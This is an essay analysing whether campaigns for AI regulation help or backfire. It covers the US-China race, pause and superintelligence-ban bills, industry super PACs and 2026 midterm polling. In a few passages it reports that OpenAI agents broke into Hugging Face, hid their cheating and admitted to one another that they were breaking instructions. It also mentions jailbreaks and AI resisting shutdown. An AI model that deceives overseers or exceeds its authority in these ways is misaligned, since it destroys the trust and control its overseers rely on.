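Supporters of campaigning often reply that the race has already started, so one more warning can't do much to encourage it. Statements by the American government in late 2026 mostly support them. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Trump answered that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Three days later, at the APEC summit in Shenzhen, Trump called the United States the world leader in superintelligence and opposed anything that would "control or stifle" it (News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026)). (He uses "superintelligence"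 to mean AI in general, so this was not a claim to have built a system that surpasses humans.)

Courtney's small petition seems unlikely to make a president with these views value AI more highly. But the race of late 2026 is still far short of a crash programme. Governments could still take over companies' projects, pay for much larger ones, or drop safety tests. In *Threading the Needle*, Leicht rejected the idea that AI's move into national security was inevitable, and warned that treating it as inevitable could help bring it about. A warning could still make things worse if it contained new information about capabilities and came from someone officials trust.

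Amodei's September essay gave American officials reasons both to race and to hold back. He predicted that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers slowed down. That is frightening, but a military planner could also learn from it what such agents could do. He said that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger and called for continued limits on chip sales to China, but he also said that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation.

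The essay's passages about China drew criticism in Beijing. A foreign ministry spokesperson, asked about the essay, criticised "fearmongering" and vicious competition, and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Lizzi Lee, a researcher at the Asia Society Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the obvious question for China was how it would cooperate on safety with a country that was restricting its access to computing power. A warning that names a rival can therefore make the rival less willing to stop, which strengthens the case for racing at home.

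However, officials in both countries did hear about danger. In late September the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which differ mainly in whether they call the technology "SI" or "AI". In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Xi Jinping told Trump in Shenzhen that AI must always remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made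 with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

A channel for AI accidents suggests that officials care about more than power. But none of these measures requires either country to slow down or give up much, and the Hugging Face break-in could have prompted them without any campaign. Xi has another reason to favour cooperation, since a country that is behind benefits from shared rules and technology. In a July speech he said that AI should not be a "solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

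Trump's Shenzhen speech suggests which kind of warning could still make a difference. He called AI "almost completely good" with "some bad elements". Speeches are a poor guide to private beliefs, but this sounds like someone who already values winning very highly and is fairly confident of keeping control. Hearing more about AI's capability would change little, while an explanation of how people could lose control might be news to him. But a president who is sure China will continue has less reason to act on that news. The race makes another warning less harmful, but also less useful unless the campaigner has something to offer about China.

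Members of Congress may be easier to influence than a president. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay about the danger of losing control to superintelligence. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared it and called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. As the model would predict, she responded to a warning about control by asking for restraint, though she may well have wanted both measures before she read the essay.

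### What to put in the letter

*AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* recommends explaining the risk of extinction itself rather than relying on dangers that officials might hope to turn against an enemy. ControlAI's campaign statement mostly does this. Its claim that superintelligence "would compromise national and global security" is riskier, because defence officials often respond to a national security threat by acquiring the threatening technology themselves.

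A voter can reduce this risk by adding that a superintelligence nobody can control would be as dangerous in American or British hands as in Chinese ones, which removes much of the reason to build one first. Asking the representative to support talks with China on limits that both sides can check would also help, and would answer the objection that a law binding only one country might push development abroad. A description of how AI could shut down a power grid is best left out, since it may attract governments to the technology more than it restrains them.

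## Whether campaigns produce laws that miss the danger

A letter that avoids making AI sound like a weapon can still help pass the wrong law. Lawmakers have many reasons to regulate AI, such as jobs, fraud and bioweapons, and a law that deals with one of these may do nothing about extinction. An early law or definition could even do harm if it becomes hard to replace with a better one, a problem known as lock-in. Critics also argue that a pause, which does address extinction, could backfire, and that campaigns move too slowly to keep up with the technology.

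### Rules that companies can satisfy

*AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* says that passing the wrong law is a greater danger than an AI race. It criticises campaigners who fear extinction but argue for rules on other grounds, hoping to slow AI down a little, build a framework for later laws, or get to know policymakers.

The author guesses that governments would rather manage a technology's side effects than stop it. If campaigners talk only about bioweapons or jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules), they will probably get laws about those problems, which companies can solve. In the author's hypothetical example, OpenAI spends $2 billion on preventing jailbreaks, and Anthropic sells a service that removes dangerous biology from training data. Both companies obey the law and keep building more capable models, until one of the models pursues its own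 goals and kills everyone.

Campaigners could try to strengthen the law before that happens. But they would have to get the attention of lawmakers who think they have already dealt with AI, convince them of a danger that sounds stranger, and explain why the campaign had never mentioned it. They would also need support from people who had agreed to delay AI's economic benefits only until companies fixed jailbreaks. Campaigners would now be asking those people to keep waiting for an unrelated reason, while AI companies told them they didn't have to.

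The first half of this argument is convincing, because a model can refuse every request for a bioweapon and still be impossible to control. It is less clear that the first law makes a second one harder to pass. Without any law, campaigners would still have to persuade lawmakers of the less familiar danger of losing control, and there would be no agency staff testing models who might notice a problem. The loss of trust is a real harm, but campaigners can avoid it by mentioning extinction from the start.

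One commenter defended modest rules with invented numbers. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI becomes dangerous slowly and a 20% chance that it does so fast. If modest rules work half the time in the slow case and never in the fast one, they succeed 40% of the time overall. A strategy that works 5% of the time in either case does much worse. The post's author doubted that the slow case was so safe, because an AI as good as the best human hackers, but much faster, could already kill everyone. So they disagree mostly about whether rules that fall short of stopping dangerous development can prevent extinction.

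After talking to people who work in policy, the author came to think it might be fine to use other risks to get a meeting, then talk about extinction as well. They had originally suggested that explaining the danger might matter more than proposing specific rules, but learned that many policymakers respond better to a conversation that starts with a draft bill. They did not become more relaxed about lobbying, because people in Washington told them that some of the mistakes the author had worried about had already happened. The author later added that they had changed their mind further and that the post no longer fully represented their views.

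However, being honest about extinction does not guarantee a law about it. ControlAI talks almost entirely about extinction, but the British government still responded to the group's proposed ban by exploring narrower measures on national security.

### What a pause could cost

Companies can't satisfy a pause by fixing jailbreaks, but a pause could cause other problems. In a September 2023 Effective Altruism Forum debate on pausing AI, Nora Belrose, a researcher at the AI non-profit EleutherAI, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that a pause would increase the risk of catastrophe. She said that safety researchers would have only GPT-4 and weaker models to study, that progress could be dangerously fast once the pause ended, and that development would move underground or to countries with looser rules.

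Fast progress after a pause is possible because chips and ideas can pile up while nobody is allowed to use them. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that AI normally advances by one step a year, that a two-year pause stops it completely, and that it then advances three times as fast until it has caught up. That takes one year:

| Steps to a dangerous system | Arrival without a pause | Arrival with a pause | Delay |
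|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 2 years 4 months | 16 months |
| 2 | 2 years | 2 years 8 months | 8 months |
| 3 or more | 3 years or more | the same | none |

The pause gives people some extra time if danger is close, but none if it is three or more steps away. In that case, they also get one year instead of three to adapt to the steps in between. This supports what the blogger Scott Alexander, summarising the debate, called a "surgical pause", which would begin only when AI is nearly dangerous and also useful for safety research.

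Full catch-up is a pessimistic assumption, though. Researchers improve their methods partly by running large experiments, which a pause would prevent, and companies may buy fewer chips if they can't use them. If AI progress returned to its normal speed after the pause, every later system would arrive two years late.

Others in the debate had different pauses in mind. David Manheim, a policy researcher, favoured lasting international oversight over a short halt, to avoid a sudden rush when the halt ended. Matthew Barnett, who studies AI progress, worried instead that a pause might never end and that enforcing it worldwide would require very intrusive powers.

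Of Belrose's arguments, the one about research has weakened the most over time. A pause in 2023 would have left safety researchers with models that could do little on their own, but in 2026 they can study the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), those agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their instructions. Researchers could spend years studying why the agents did this without needing a more capable model.

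Belrose was also optimistic about controlling AI, because developers can inspect and adjust every part of a neural network. The break-in makes it harder to assume that control will keep up with capability, though it doesn't prove her wrong. Even without a pause, we can no longer safely assume that progress will be steady, because AI systems that do AI research could cause a sudden jump.

Her point about other countries has held up better. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reports that a central argument against strict limits is still that China might continue while America slowed down. American companies are unlikely to move to China. Amodei has dismissed threats to do so as a negotiating tactic, and technology companies already pay a great deal to stay in Silicon Valley. But investment can still move, and an American cloud provider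 that could not train its own model might offer its customers a Chinese one.

### What the two bills would ban

Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill show how campaigners and their allies handle these problems when they draft laws. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* credits Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, with helping to write the British text.

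| | American bill | British bill, as drafted by ControlAI |
|---|---|---|
| Banned system | One that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | One that could seriously damage UK security by defeating or evading the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police |
| Limits on earlier work | Pause on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, then charters and federal approval | Offences for improving certain dangerous skills and for automating AI research |
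| Longest prison sentence | 20 years | Life |
| Other countries | Duty to seek a ban abroad, and export controls | Duty to seek a worldwide ban, but no offence for work done wholly abroad |

Both bills target loss of control, so neither makes the mistake that worried the LessWrong author. Their difficulty is in defining what they should cover.

The American bill's scope depends on which humans it compares AI with, and in which domains. An existing chatbot might beat a typical adult at most written tests, but not leading experts at most jobs. The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have already narrowed their definition once. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary released on 3 September, included systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across "a broad range" of domains. By 23 September, a system had to exceed human abilities across "most domains", according to Common Dreams'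 *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The later definition excludes an AI that only matches people, which is roughly what many researchers mean by AGI, unless it could also disempower humanity.

Other parts of the bill are more likely to affect existing systems. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar highlighted a ban on AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify its own functions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to fit the deception criterion. In a press release reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the sponsors claim that AI models can already create new viruses and automate research into smarter AI. If Casar describes the bill accurately,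 it would probably ban some existing systems. Read literally, a ban on AI that can deceive people might cover almost every chatbot.

The bill may not make self-modification illegal. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes it as a warning sign to watch for. Companies would want to know whether it is illegal, because their staff could face 20 years in prison.

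The pause has a clearer threshold, since developers can estimate how many operations a training run will take. By outside estimates, training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about twice as many operations as the bill's threshold. The pause would therefore cover new systems on a scale that leading companies reached more than three years ago, as well as changes to existing ones.

The British bill contains no comparison with human intelligence. Pinsent Masons quotes the definition in the version Sobel introduced, and it matches ControlAI's draft almost word for word. A hacking system that could disable the police and the army might meet this definition even if it couldn't hold a conversation. This is a sensible way to define a danger to the state, but people who support "a ban on superintelligence" may not expect it.

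ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would make it a crime to try to improve certain dangerous skills in an AI model, though having those skills would not by itself make a model illegal. The skills are hacking, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other dangerous technology, all with little human involvement. An improvement counts if a qualified evaluator would consider it meaningful. A company could keep its current model, but might commit a crime by deliberately training a successor that was better at hacking. If the successor improved by accident, a court would presume a substantial risk of developing superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to show that the company had ignored the risk, or had gone ahead when a reasonable developer would not have.

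### Safety research under a ban

Belrose's worry about lost research applies to ControlAI's draft in a way she didn't discuss. The draft bars anyone accused of deliberately developing superintelligence, or helping to, from arguing in their defence that the work was meant to be beneficial or was part of research for another purpose. A safety researcher who trained a model to hack to learn how to stop it could therefore face prosecution. The wording prevents companies from excusing any work by calling it safety research, but licensing particular experiments would do this with less harm to research.

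The draft also makes automating AI research a crime, punishable by up to life in prison. AI systems could not choose research questions, run experiments or design specialised chips unless a person approved each important stage in advance. This addresses one of the most likely routes to losing control of AI. But the draft makes no exception for automated safety research, so people who hope AI will help solve alignment have a reason to oppose it.

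The American bill handles one part of this better. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to resist shutdown, so the sponsors evidently expect some work on existing models to continue. It is less clear how much could continue before the department opened, because the pause would start at once and covers modifying advanced systems.

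The pause would end once the government had staffed a department and written a set of rules, even if no one had shown that AI was safe. Depending on its view of the pause, a government could end it early by hiring quickly and writing weak rules, or prolong it for years by leaving a few posts empty. After the pause, according to Stan, companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI, so the rush that Belrose feared would depend on how freely the department granted charters.

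### What happens abroad

Neither bill depends on other countries acting. The American pause would begin immediately, and the British ban would take effect three months after becoming law. Casar acknowledged, according to Roll Call, that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Sanders answered the argument about China by comparing AI to nuclear weapons, which Reagan negotiated over with Gorbachev. The comparison gives some hope for a treaty, but Reagan did not disarm unilaterally.

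Britain risks less by legislating first, because fewer of the leading developers work there. The main exception is Google DeepMind, which is based in London. Under ControlAI's draft bill, work counts as British if a substantial part of the technical or organisational steps takes place in the UK. DeepMind therefore could not escape the law simply by renting computers abroad. It might escape by moving the whole project abroad, in which case Britain would lose both the project and the power to inspect it.

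ControlAI's draft would require the government to host or co-host a ministerial meeting on superintelligence twice a year and to report annually on its progress towards a treaty. The government would also have to plan for a superintelligence built by another country, and rehearse the plan every six months. The draft names only Britain's Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as governments that Britain must consult. Ministers could choose whether to consult China, which matters at least as much.

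ControlAI's ban also applies to the British state. If a minister read a warning about superintelligence and decided that Britain needed to build it first, building it would be a crime unless Parliament changed the law. This is a useful safeguard against the race described earlier, and American campaigners could ask for an equally explicit one.

### Whether campaigns can keep up

Leicht, who expects a mass movement to produce misguided proposals, argues in *A Moving Target* that useful AI policies change faster than campaigns can. ControlAI's staff began collecting signatures in September 2024 and had a bill before Parliament two years later. In that time AI agents, once a minor concern, began breaking into companies. A campaign that needs a simple demand to recruit supporters can't easily change it every six months.

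The American bill's threshold shows how a rule can go out of date. If each year researchers halved the computing power needed for a given level of ability, a system that takes 10^25 operations today would take about an eighth of that in three years. It would then escape the pause, and it would also escape the charter requirement if the same threshold applied. A new training method could make the threshold irrelevant sooner.

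Both bills include ways to adapt. The American department would write the detailed rules, with advice from a scientific board, and the ban on systems that could disempower humanity would apply however companies trained them. ControlAI's draft would let the Home Secretary add new dangerous skills with Parliament's approval. It would also require a review, at least every six months, of whether the precautions for developers were adequate and no stricter than necessary. These arrangements don't fully answer Leicht, because they depend on future officials using their powers well. But campaigners don't have to predict every technical change if the law gives competent officials the job of keeping up.

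Waiting would not solve the problem either. If AI keeps accelerating, a lasting rule will be harder to write in 2028 than in 2026. Delay makes sense if a hasty law is likely to do harm, or if campaigners expect to know much more soon, but not just because any law would eventually need changing.

### Whether anyone knows what to ask for

The case for acting now rests on the claim that some proposals are already reliably good. Former advocates at the Center for AI Policy have made this claim most confidently. They argue that researchers understand the danger well enough to know that some regulation is needed, even without knowing whether superintelligence will arrive in 2027 or 2047.

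They estimate that even strict rules would be cheap. The group's own proposals would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry about $1 billion, less than 1% of its 2025 revenue. For comparison, they value a life at $1 million, which makes a 0.1% chance of avoiding a billion deaths worth $1 trillion. They also doubt that such rules would create a monopoly, because a company that can spend a billion dollars training a model can afford a million for an audit.

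The arithmetic is correct, but the 0.1% is an assumption. With a billion lives at stake, compliance costs hardly matter, and the result depends almost entirely on whether the law makes catastrophe more or less likely. If the law had a 0.2% chance of causing the same disaster, the same calculation would put the expected harm at $2 trillion. The estimate is therefore a good reply to companies that complain about paperwork, but not to critics who fear that a law would make AI more dangerous.

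It is hard to see how a law requiring audits or second opinions could make the danger worse. The most likely way is that officials would relax because an auditor had signed a form. A pause or a ban could do more good or more harm, since it could prevent the dangerous system or push its development somewhere worse. Roll Call reported that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". In the Los Angeles Times, a Google DeepMind engineer who thinks catastrophe is the most likely outcome supported the ban. Someone that pessimistic has less to lose from a drastic law, so even people who agree on what each bill would do may disagree about supporting it.

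### Changing a law later

Legislatures can amend bad laws, and early AI rules such as Biden's executive order and the EU's AI Act have been fragile. But these examples show that governments can loosen rules. People worried about extinction will mostly need to tighten them, and companies will resist that more.

In ControlAI's draft, the penalty for ignoring the required precautions refers to the wrong subsection, which would be easy to fix. The definition of superintelligence would be harder to change once companies had planned around it and courts had interpreted it. It could also spread, since Pinsent Masons reports that ControlAI is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans. It is better to argue about definitions and research exemptions before a bill passes, and a constituent can support the bill and ask for changes in the same letter.

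The risk of lock-in also depends on the type of law. A duty to report incidents gives nobody permission to do anything, and the reports can reveal what a stricter law should cover. A charter is riskier, because companies that have one may defend a weak system that keeps out competitors. A weak federal law that pre-empts (overrides or forbids) state laws on the same subject would be worse still. States could no longer try anything stronger, and campaigners would have to win in Congress again.

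Doing nothing causes lock-in too. While lawmakers wait, companies build data centres, hospitals and banks come to rely on new models, and pension funds buy shares in the companies that make them. All of this gives more people a reason to oppose a pause. A reporting law would do little to stop it, so a stricter law may become harder to pass even if campaigners take the safe option of asking for transparency.

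## Whether campaigns provoke stronger opposition

A campaign can also make the next law harder to pass by provoking opponents who can spend far more than its supporters. Critics worry that pressing for strict AI rules will prompt the industry to fight back and turn a concern shared by voters in both parties into a partisan dispute. In the United States, organised opposition to AI regulation grew quickly after the first big safety bill. But companies fight costly rules in every industry, so campaigners are responsible only for the opposition that would not have appeared without them.

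### California's first attempt

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to follow a safety plan and be able to shut the models down. The state's attorney general could have sued them if their failures caused serious harm. Wiener called the bill "light-touch" because it matched voluntary promises that companies such as OpenAI had already made (Fortune, 2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, after a "pitched debate" that divided AI researchers as well as companies and politicians (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

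Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) argued that companies mostly wanted to avoid liability for harm done by their models, and made other arguments because they couldn't admit it. Jacobin is a socialist magazine critical of the industry, but the motive is plausible. It would also have led companies to oppose any liability law, even if its supporters had never mentioned extinction. Scott Alexander, who supported the bill on his blog Astral Codex Ten, named the former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among its opponents. He thought the firm ran the most confrontational campaign but may not have had the most political influence.

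California went on to regulate AI after the fight. In his veto message, Newsom supported the bill's aims and announced a new effort to write rules. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill that Wiener had also written. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, but it leaves out the shutdown requirement. Perhaps a bill this mild could have passed in 2024, in which case asking for more delayed regulation by a year. But Newsom announced the new effort as he vetoed the first bill, so that bill probably helped bring about SB 53.

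### The 99–1 vote

In 2025 the industry's allies added a ten-year ban on state AI laws to President Trump's tax and spending bill. The ban was the top priority for large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

SB 1047 may have been one reason companies wanted the moratorium on state AI laws, but they had many others. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes a letter from 40 state attorneys general, who said the ban would affect hundreds of existing and pending laws, including protections for patients, artists and consumers. Companies would have gained a lot from the ban even if nobody had proposed a law about catastrophic risk.

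The variety of laws at stake also produced an unusual alliance against the ban. On the left, the advocacy group Demand Progress organised more than 140 civil society groups. On the right, opponents included the House Freedom Caucus and the advocacy arm of the Heritage Foundation, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked congressional leaders to drop the ban (Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* (2025)). Many of their states had AI laws to protect.

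Ordinary voters took part too. Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) describes how the conservative activist Mike Davis went on Steve Bannon's show and urged viewers to call their senators about this "AI amnesty". Davis later told The Verge that 3,000 people had contacted their senators a total of 9,000 times. If all of those contacts went to Republicans, each of the 53 Republican senators received about 170 on average. That isn't many for offices that may hear from thousands of people a week, but these callers came from the senators' own side and all wanted the same thing.

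The ban's supporters had also made a mistake by tying it to federal grants for AI and broadband, a change Senator Ted Cruz made to satisfy Senate rules. Opponents then warned that states with AI laws could lose their share of a $42 billion broadband programme, according to Axios (2025).

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the ban's most vocal Republican critic, negotiated a compromise with Cruz for a five-year ban that exempted some laws protecting children and people's likenesses. Advocacy groups argued that a loophole would still endanger Tennessee's protections, and she abandoned the deal within 24 hours, as IAPP reported. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban.

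The campaign changed fewer minds than the margin suggests. If every Democrat opposed the ban, four Republicans could defeat it, and at least that many had already criticised it in public. Once Blackburn left the deal, the ban was probably lost, so other Republicans gained little by defending it. The calls may have mattered most in the hours when she was deciding, but the governors, the broadband money and the lobbying of her office also pushed her to leave the deal, so nobody can say how much difference the 9,000 contacts made.

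People who worry about extinction benefited from a campaign that was mostly about other things. If the ban had survived, California could have passed SB 53 only by putting federal money at risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI policy group that helped organise the coalition, said the campaign won because the ban threatened so many laws that voters cared about. A ban aimed only at safety rules for frontier models might have had far fewer opponents.

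The victory did not last long. By November 2025 House Republicans were considering a similar ban in a defence bill, Trump was calling for "one Federal Standard", and a draft executive order proposed a task force to challenge state AI laws in court (JURIST, *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation*, 2025).

### The industry's super PAC

Eight weeks after the 99–1 vote, investors and executives launched the super PAC network Leading the Future. According to Fortune (2025), it promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake America, and the politicians who support them. The timing suggests that the industry turned to election spending because it lost in the Senate.

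Safety campaigners helped to inflict that defeat, so they may deserve some of the blame for the super PAC. However, its founders already had the idea and the money. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62* reported that they modelled it on Fairshake, a super PAC set up by the cryptocurrency industry. Piper (2026) notes in *The crypto playbook doesn't work for AI* that Andreessen Horowitz had also invested in Fairshake. The prospect of ordinary financial regulation was enough to prompt the industry to create Fairshake, even though nobody had campaigned against cryptocurrency as a threat to human survival.

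By April 2026 Silicon Valley was spending to fend off a "growing patchwork of state rules", according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026). Many of those rules had nothing to do with existential risk, so a super PAC like Leading the Future would probably have appeared without any safety campaign, though perhaps later.

Campaigners also gained a rich ally in Public First, a rival network that supports stricter rules. By the summer of 2026 it had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, compared with Leading the Future's $125 million (Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026)). Leading the Future's backers can also spend in other ways. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts the total political contributions of two of them, Marc Andreessen and Ben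 Horowitz, at $116 million, mostly to Republicans. Even so, the contest was far more even than if billionaires had faced only volunteers. But the campaign for strict regulation now depends partly on Anthropic, a company it aims to regulate.

### The attack on Alex Bores

Safety legislation had a much clearer effect on whom the industry attacked. Leading the Future's biggest target was Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's safety law for frontier models. When he ran in a 2026 Democratic primary for Congress in Manhattan, Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost to Micah Lasher in June.

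Industry money may not have caused Bores's loss, though the loss looks like a warning to any politician who takes up AI safety. He had nearly twice as much AI money on his side as against him, and Piper reported the day before the vote that he had gained support since the attacks began. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, so the industry spent $8 million against Bores and another supporter of regulation won.

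The attack also lost the industry some of its own support. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had already given Leading the Future $25 million. After the Bores race, he dropped a plan to give another $25 million because OpenAI's employees objected so strongly, NDTV Profit reported. Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic donor, said he would not donate again. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). As the losing candidate, he has reason to emphasize any benefit, but the donors' withdrawal supports his claim.

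The more lasting harm could be that legislators become afraid to propose safety bills. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of big technology companies, said that Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers into avoiding AI safety (Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*). A state legislator considering a safety bill may remember the $8 million, forget who else was running, and never propose the bill, and nobody would count that as a loss. Wiener's example offers such a legislator some reassurance, since he won a seat in Congress in November with Public First's help.

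### Why win rates do not measure influence

After the November 2026 midterms both networks claimed success. Public First had spent more than $63 million, by its own count, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won. Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, according to NDTV Profit, which noted that two of its races were still uncalled. That makes Leading the Future's success rate 85% and Public First's 59%. (A tracker cited by Stan counted only $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. The networks' own totals are higher, perhaps partly because they also spent on other races, such as the one for governor of Florida.)

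These win rates depend mostly on which candidates a group chooses. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one group backs 40 candidates who cannot lose and eight in evenly matched races, and that its money makes no difference. It will still win 44 of 48 races on average, or 92%. Another group backs 17 candidates in evenly matched races and raises each one's chance of winning from 50% to 60%. It will win about 10 of 17, or roughly 60%, even though it had an influence and the first group did not. Ten wins would not prove that influence, because a group with none would win at least 10 of 17 even races about 31% of the time.

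Fairshake's record shows how much choosing safe seats can raise a win rate. White (2026) calculated in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also preferred candidates who were likely to win. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that, by late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The largest late gamble by Leading the Future's allies was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline", in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

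Spending on safe seats can still be worthwhile, because the primary is often the only real contest in such a district, and a donation can get a lobbyist a meeting with the winner even if the money did not affect the result. But candidates don't reliably adopt the positions of the groups that support them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat whom it also supported, wants federal guardrails. A better test of influence will be whether the members it helped vote differently from similar members it did not help.

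Its advertising also did little to turn the public against AI safety, because much of it was about other subjects. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns. One praised McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement, while another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Both networks used such generic messages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). A network that thought voters would welcome weaker AI rules would presumably have advertised its candidates' support for those rules.

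### What voters objected to

Voters had turned against the industry by November, mostly for reasons that had little to do with extinction. They approved limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which data centres were a major factor for many voters and large majorities opposed having one built nearby.

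Two surveys help explain what these votes meant. In an August survey of 1,000 Americans, 65% opposed having a data centre in their community. Asked why, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% noise and other effects on daily life, and 10% the cost of water and electricity. Another 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and the companies behind it (Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026)). In an October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll that asked directly about AI's risks, a third of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction, but 65% saw a high risk to jobs and 73% a high risk of AI hacking into secure systems (The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

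A third is still a lot of people, and concern about control is more widespread than concern about extinction. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about 80% of adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Lawmakers who want to limit superintelligence can fairly claim public support, but they can't treat a vote against a data centre as a vote for their bill. They could satisfy many data-centre opponents by protecting the local water supply.

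AI did not decide the election either. In the Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of respondents called AI very important to their vote, compared with 84% for the economy, and AI ranked 11th of 16 issues. This is compatible with the exit polls, because voters can call several things a major factor. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and voters were also angry about living costs and the war in Iran, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* pointed out.

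The August survey found that opponents of data centres were more likely to favour Democrats, even after adjustment for party and ideology. Data centres may have won votes for Democrats, or people who already liked a Democratic candidate may have adopted the candidate's view. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Whether AI has become a party issue

The longest record of opinion by party comes from the Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). It tracks the share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, which isn't the same as wanting regulation:

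| Year | Republicans | Democrats | Which party is more concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% | Republicans by 14 points |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% | Republicans by 14 |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | Republicans by 13 |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% | Republicans by 9 |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | Democrats by 1 |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% | Democrats by 7 |

In 2021, Republicans were more concerned about AI than Democrats. Democrats are now more concerned, but the gap is half as large. The 2025 figures showed little difference between the parties, but Democrats have grown steadily more concerned relative to Republicans since 2023, mostly because of changes at the extremes. Concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while it hardly changed among moderates in both parties. If that continues, AI will look much more like other partisan issues by 2028.

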